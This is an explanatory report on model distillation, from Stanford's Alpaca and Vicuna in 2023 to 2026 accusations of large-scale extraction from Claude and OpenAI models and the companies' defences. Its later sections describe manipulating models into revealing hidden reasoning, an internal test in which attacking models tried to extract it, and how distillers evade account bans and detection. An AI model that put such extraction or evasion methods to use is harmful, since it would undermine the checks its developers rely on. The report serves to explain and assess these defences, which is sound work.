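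Variant's *License to Distill* makes a similar distinction between how a developer gets a model's outputs and what it does with them. It concludes that an AI company has a good case against people who use fake accounts or get around a ban, but a much weaker one against an authorised customer who trains a model on the outputs. Variant is an investment firm that openly favours distillation as a check on the largest AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, its reasoning fits the court decisions reasonably well, and it suggests that OpenAI would have found it hard to win a case against Stanford.

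AI companies that sue also risk undermining their own defences. In December 2025, a New York judge confirmed in a case against OpenAI that copyright law preempts unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Unjust enrichment is a different claim from breach of contract, but a company that benefits from preemption when publishers sue it would find it awkward to argue against preemption when it sues a competitor.

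*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most commercial APIs still prohibit customers from training competing models on the outputs. Meta included a similar rule in its licence for LLaMA 2 but dropped it for Llama 3.1 in July 2024. McCabe does not think such contracts are illegitimate, but he wants courts to examine more closely those that give a company control over something copyright law has left unowned.

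Even if OpenAI had won, a judgment against Stanford would not have removed the data from other people's computers.

### Stanford's own licence

Stanford released the data under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that permits copying and adaptation for noncommercial purposes. The Alpaca team added that models trained on the data should not be used outside research. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so Stanford could have stopped offering the file but could not have cancelled the permission already given to people who followed the licence terms.

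Stanford would have had trouble enforcing the rules against everyone else. The licence depends on copyright, and a model generated nearly all of the data. Stanford might have claimed a copyright in the collection, but US law requires some creativity in selecting or arranging the material, and Stanford's code selected the records automatically by length, banned words and similarity. A contract claim modelled on *ProCD* would have needed proof that the downloader had agreed to the terms, which is hard to show when anyone can download the file without clicking "I agree".

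The team treated Alpaca's weights more carefully, because these contained most of Meta's work. It published only a weight diff:

Δ = W(Alpaca) − W(LLaMA)

If a weight was 0.120 in LLaMA and 0.123 in Alpaca, the file contains 0.003, which is useless without the LLaMA weight. According to Stanford's page on Hugging Face, users need to get LLaMA from Meta, convert it to the right format and run a short program that adds the two sets of numbers.

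By releasing only a weight diff, Stanford respected Meta's right to decide who received LLaMA. If Meta had removed every unauthorised copy, only approved researchers could have used the diff. But the leaked copy contained the same weights, so it worked just as well. The diff therefore protected Stanford from the accusation that it was distributing LLaMA, but did little to restrict who could use Alpaca. Other projects, such as alpaca.cpp, distributed LLaMA along with the fine-tuning.

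### ShareGPT closes its interface

ShareGPT shut down the public interface that let programs download its conversations in bulk, but only after several people had used it to do so. Shutting it down earlier would have made the conversations much harder to collect.

LMSYS did not release Vicuna's training data, but a similar dataset was soon online. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes a collection scraped before ShareGPT's interface closed, and attributes the scraping to an anonymous 4chan user. The collection grew from about 52,000 conversations to about 90,000, more than LMSYS had used.

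This collection was not identical to Vicuna's data. The conversations were still in raw HTML, and the uploader warned that they included standard refusals and other text that people should filter out before training. But LMSYS had published the steps it used to clean its own copy, so other developers could clean this one in much the same way without LMSYS's permission or files.

The uploader gave two reasons why anyone could use the conversations freely: US law does not protect machine-written text, and OpenAI's terms don't apply to people who aren't using its service. Henderson and Lemley's analysis broadly supports both, but only for the text ChatGPT wrote. ShareGPT's users wrote the rest. A short question probably has no copyright, but a user who pasted in a story or a long, original prompt may well own the rights to it, and the uploader could not give those rights away by posting the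 conversations on 4chan.

The users arguably had the best reason to want the data withdrawn, since some conversations may contain personal information, but they had little power to withdraw it. Deleting the original page on ShareGPT would not affect the scraped copy. A user could ask Hugging Face to remove a conversation, but would first have to know that it was in the collection.

Closing the interface did not end this kind of collection either, as Yan and colleagues' 2025 dataset of publicly shared conversations shows.

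### Dolly and the commercial question

OpenAI's terms changed what some companies were willing to sell. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, announced a chatbot called Dolly on 24 March 2023. Databricks trained Dolly on Alpaca's data but started from GPT-J, a two-year-old open model with 6 billion parameters, rather than LLaMA. The training took 30 minutes on one machine (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, *Hello Dolly*). It cost $30, according to a later Databricks announcement that Stephen's Lighthouse reposted.

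Customers immediately asked whether they could use Dolly commercially. Ali Ghodsi, Databricks' chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the answer was "unfortunately 'no'", because the training data included OpenAI's text. In its own announcement, the company had answered "probably not!", which was more accurate because no court had ruled on the question. But Databricks wanted to sell to businesses, which do not want to build products on a model they may not be allowed to use.

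Databricks therefore replaced the data. It held a contest among its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, and released the new model, Dolly 2.0, on 12 April. VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use* describes a 12-billion-parameter model built on Pythia, another open base model, and trained only on the employees' writing. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, called it "MUCH more interesting" than the first version. Databricks published all 15,000 question-and-answer pairs under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use.

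OpenAI's ban had led Databricks to pay for new data without a lawsuit or, as far as the company reported, even a complaint. Other developers also preferred the new data. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Dolley 2 dataset*, KnutJaegersberg asked the developer of another chatbot to add it because its licence was "clean", while Alpaca's data was for research only. The developer promised to include it in the next version.

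But this effect was uneven. Databricks and Nomic had read the same kind of terms and made opposite decisions. Another commenter in the same discussion was confused that Nomic had trained GPT4All-J on OpenAI's outputs and released it under the Apache licence, which permits commercial use. The commenter suggested that either Nomic had made a mistake or training on OpenAI's outputs was not a problem.

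The ban also did not remove Alpaca's data or the first Dolly. It mostly influenced companies with customers and a reputation to lose. Hobbyists using Alpaca at home had much less to fear from it, and fraudsters would ignore it.

### What if Stanford had published nothing?

Most of what a developer needed to make a model like Alpaca was available before 13 March. The self-instruct method and its data were public, anyone could find LLaMA, and OpenAI had just cut the price of its outputs by 90%. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, told The Stanford Daily that the dataset was "just a combination of known ideas".

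Still, several later projects used Stanford's work, and it is worth checking whether they could have managed without it:

| Model | What it took from Stanford | What it could have used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Training code | Its own code, with the same ShareGPT data |
| Koala | Part of its data | ShareGPT and HC3 alone |
| GPT4All | The idea | The published self-instruct method |
| LLaMA-GPT4 | 52,000 instructions | Self-instruct's instructions |
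| Alpaca-LoRA | Data and prompt template | New data, for about $50 |
| Dolly 1 | Data | New data, for about $50 |

Koala provides the best evidence, because its developers also trained a version without Alpaca's data, and it did at least as well as the version with it. Vicuna did not rely heavily on Stanford either. LMSYS could probably have written its own training code, as Eric Wang did for Alpaca-LoRA in about a day. Microsoft's developers could have had GPT-4 answer the older self-instruct questions, although Stanford had found those less diverse than its own.

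Alpaca-LoRA and the first Dolly depended on Stanford much more, because the finished file saved their developers far more in work than the $50.

The Stanford project took a little under two months. A group that started on the day Meta announced LLaMA and worked at the same pace would have finished in late April, about six weeks after Alpaca. It might have finished sooner, because part of Stanford's work was figuring out the method. A group that used ShareGPT could have skipped generating data. Even if Stanford had published nothing, I would expect the first similar model to have appeared by the end of May.

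That estimate assumes that other groups would have tried. Taori and colleagues mentioned three other open projects already under way, OpenChatKit, Open Assistant and Carper AI, so interest in open chatbots did not begin with Alpaca. But LMSYS named Alpaca as an inspiration for Vicuna, and Nomic began collecting its data a week after Alpaca came out. Stanford had shown that a few hundred dollars was enough to train such a model, which gave other groups a reason to start. Without that result, some would have started later and many hobbyists might not have started at all. Alpaca's absence would probably have reduced the number of copies in March and April more than it delayed the first one.

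Meta's decision mattered more than Stanford's. The first Dolly showed that developers could make a chatbot by training an older open model, instead of LLaMA, on Alpaca's data. But Conover and colleagues did not claim that Dolly was state of the art, and their only evidence was a handful of sample answers. Asked for five science fiction books, it listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. OPT, another older open model, did much worse than LLaMA on Wang, Ivison and colleagues' mathematics test after the same training. If Meta had kept LLaMA to itself, developers could still have copied ChatGPT's style that spring, but they would have had to use a much weaker model.

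## Can AI companies prevent such copying now?

In early 2023, anyone could buy answers from OpenAI's models or download ones that users had posted. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were closing thousands of accounts and hiding the part of their models' output that is most useful for training. Both reported large reductions in what outsiders could extract. They also had more to lose than in 2023, because the companies they named as copiers had strong base models of their own.

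### From 52,000 answers to 16 million

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 300 times the number of examples in Alpaca's dataset, but the three companies' shares were very unequal:

| Developer | Teacher | Requests or examples | Compared with Alpaca |
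|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Alpaca), 2023 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 1 |
| Nomic AI (GPT4All), 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | About 1 million | 19 times |
| DeepSeek | Claude | More than 150,000 | 3 times |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | More than 3.4 million | 65 times |
| MiniMax | Claude | More than 13 million | 250 times |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total and sent Claude far fewer requests than Nomic had sent OpenAI in a week. But the counts probably understate how much text the copiers collected, because an exchange in which Claude writes a program can be many times longer than one of Alpaca's records, which averaged 84 tokens.

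The copiers also wanted more than finished answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Microsoft's researchers had tried a small version of this in 2023, when they trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on programming and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

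Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It described this evidence only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check much of the attribution.

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also alleged that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

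Some of the agencies' details about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so. The inconsistency doesn't disprove the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the specifics.

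China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The second point is true but does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's earlier statement that it had not deliberately added other models' text does not answer it either, and covers only the training of R1's base model.

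On 30 September, OpenAI reported another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company said that people had been trying since the first week of July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. They had manipulated the models into revealing it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), put the peak at 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July. That figure counts attempts and does not show how many succeeded. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot.

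### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

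Anthropic made a somewhat weaker claim in February, that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that Chinese developers could keep the gains from each new generation of US models they distilled. It was especially worried because AI might soon speed up AI research.

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls the number of exchanges "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often found that a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, is much more worried about distillation but also calls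 the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed".

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Lambert acknowledges in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that his team's Olmo models are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models. He calls using closed APIs this way a grey area and says American companies have done it too. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first said that AI companies generally do this. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the main advocates of the government's investigation.

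Claude's text probably helped some companies more than others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it took from its own R1 to train smaller models, so Claude's text alone is unlikely to explain its success. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American models. A large contribution from Claude is more plausible for MiniMax, which had 13 million exchanges, mostly aimed at programming by agents.

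Measuring that contribution would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the accused companies could do. The experiments at Mistral and DeepSeek that compared a teacher's text with reinforcement learning alone found gains ranging from about 2 to 13 points. The new defences may provide some indirect evidence. If they work as well as their developers report and Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, distillation is very unlikely to have been the core of those models' progress. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because a chip shortage could also cause it.

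### The defences and their measured effect

Companies first try to control who can open an account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the account types distillers had most often abused. OpenAI now requires businesses that resell direct access to its models to apply for approval.

The next defence is to look for unusual use. By Anthropic's figures, fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach. The company therefore also compares accounts, looking for signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of nearly identical requests. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but receiving tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts is unusual.

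OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic has closed some accounts within two hours of their first attempt at copying, 许 wrote in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. But Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the banned ones. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the companies' defences have had "mixed success" and that the companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

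Companies can also make each answer less useful for training. OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. OpenAI tested how much this matters by training two copies of the same student on one of its strongest models' work in programming and defensive security. One copy received summaries of the reasoning and the other received the full text. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two tests of cybersecurity skills, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, with different limits on how much the students could write:

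| Test | Stage and writing limit | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, highest limit | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, highest limit | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, highest limit | 1.5% | 13.3% |
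| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning, highest limit | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on the full reasoning helped when the students worked under a generous limit, but the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench with the lower limit. On SEC-bench Pro, a small amount of reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student's score by 29 points, after which it was 8 points behind the student trained on the full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but students can still learn a good deal from the summaries.

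Anthropic found a similar difference. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The effect also depends on the subject. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing a teacher's reasoning entirely cut students' mathematics scores from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect their ability to write code. Jiang concluded that current defences of this kind can't broadly prevent copying.

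Hiding the reasoning only works if outsiders can't get the model to reveal it. OpenAI described its protections in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. It trains its models to refuse requests to reveal their reasoning, and separate classifiers check both what customers send and what the model returns. The system also ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if anything earlier in that conversation changes.

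For its internal test, OpenAI had six attacking models try to extract the reasoning, adapting their approach as they went. They had only the information that an ordinary customer would have. The table shows how often they succeeded, as reported by 日本時事新聞:

| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
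| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

On the first measure, an attacker would need 270 times as many attempts for each success. This is a big improvement, although OpenAI ran the test itself and changed both the model and the defences between the two results. Even at a 0.2% success rate, a million attempts would produce 2,000 successes, twice as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used to teach a strong model to reason better. OpenAI therefore also needs to limit how many attempts anyone can make.

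Anthropic measured actual use, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data. That figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so it does not show that ordinary answers had become equally hard to collect. The result also covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞, while Claude is available through other companies' cloud services too. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

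These protections create problems for ordinary customers. If a developer's program shortens or edits a conversation, the model may lose its earlier reasoning and have to work the problem out again, which takes longer and costs more. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, but it now applies the restriction to every API account that uses its newest models. It says its classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, though it charges for blocked requests too. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

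Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' requests, which it reports amounted to trillions of tokens. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT in every area would take an imitation dataset closer in size to LLaMA's trillion tokens of training data. Anthropic's total probably includes a lot of prompts and repeated text, but it suggests that some copiers can now afford to work on that scale.

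### Altered answers and watermarks

The three agencies recommended another defence, which is to alter the answers subtly when a company suspects that a customer is distilling its model. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one way of doing this. The program chooses each token v with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(v)/τ + λΔ(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and Δ(v) estimates how much training on that token would harm a stand-in student. The company sets λ, which controls how strongly this harm influences the choice. If the teacher gives two tokens the same probability and λΔ is 0.7 higher for one, the program will choose that one about twice as often.

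In the experiment, this lowered the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%, while the teacher still got 80% of its answers right. Most of the reasoning looked normal, but the reasoning for a problem about schoolchildren's money contained odd fragments of computer code. Companies would have to be careful about whom they suspected, since an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would also receive the altered answers. The protection may also be weaker than such results suggest, because a student trained with the defence in mind can recover more of the lost ability.

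A watermark can help a company find out whether somebody has trained on its model's answers, but only after the copy has been made. The watermark on Stanford's demo made Alpaca favour tokens from a "green" list. A model trained on enough marked text can pick up a slight preference for the same tokens, which the company can then look for in that model's output. Suppose that half of all tokens are green and the new model chooses them 51% of the time. With the formula for Stanford's watermark, the company would need about 40,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, a level that unmarked text would hardly ever reach by chance. A chatbot can write that much text very quickly.

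### Would these defences have stopped Alpaca or Vicuna?

Stanford bought its data directly from OpenAI, while LMSYS trained Vicuna on conversations that users had posted. The same defences would have affected the two projects very differently:

| Defence | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Little effect, since Stanford was a genuine customer | None, since LMSYS did not need an account |
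| Detecting unusual use | Might have stopped it | None |
| Hiding the reasoning | None, since Stanford used only final answers | None, for the same reason |
| Altering answers | Possible if OpenAI had become suspicious | Only by altering everyone's answers |
| Watermarks | Could have revealed the copying later | Could have revealed the copying later |

Detection would have had the best chance of stopping Alpaca. Stanford's code sent the same page of instructions thousands of times, changing only the three examples, and Anthropic now looks for this kind of repetition. But the whole dataset could have come from about 3,250 successful prompts, so OpenAI would have needed to notice quickly. OpenAI might also have decided not to interfere with a small academic project that spent less than $500 on its data.

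A university group wouldn't need OpenAI to build a model like Alpaca today. Developers can download the weights of strong models and use them as teachers on their own computers, where no company can monitor their requests or close their account. Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Companies that defend a closed model against copying can therefore protect only the abilities that no open model has yet matched.

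LMSYS's method of collecting posted conversations is harder to block. The people who talked to ChatGPT were real customers asking ordinary questions, and the group that collected their conversations never contacted OpenAI. Posted conversations are less useful now that reasoning is hidden, since users can share only what they can see. Public collections are also small by current standards. Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations in 2025, which is fewer than 1% of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's February report, though one conversation can contain several exchanges. People who collect posted conversations also cannot choose the questions, as MiniMax could when it wanted to copy programming skills.

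Buying conversations from third parties could make up for part of this. An app or reseller that passes its users' requests to a model can keep the questions and answers, and could sell them later. OpenAI evidently sees this as a risk. The usage policy it introduced on 20 November forbids customers to create training data for a competing model, even if someone else trains that model. The approval process for resellers should also make it easier to find out who is supplying the data. But the rule doesn't show how common such sales are, and a buyer who has never accepted OpenAI's terms may not be bound by them. If the original requests come from real users, there may also be nothing unusual to detect. This route remains open, although it is slower and gives the buyer less control over the data than sending the requests directly.

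The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, lists the number of outputs a copier obtains among the factors that determine how capable the student model becomes, along with the computing power available to train it. Even an incomplete defence can therefore weaken the copy if it works before the copier has collected enough outputs. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could close the accounts, but it could not take back the answers MiniMax had already saved, and MiniMax went on to release the model.
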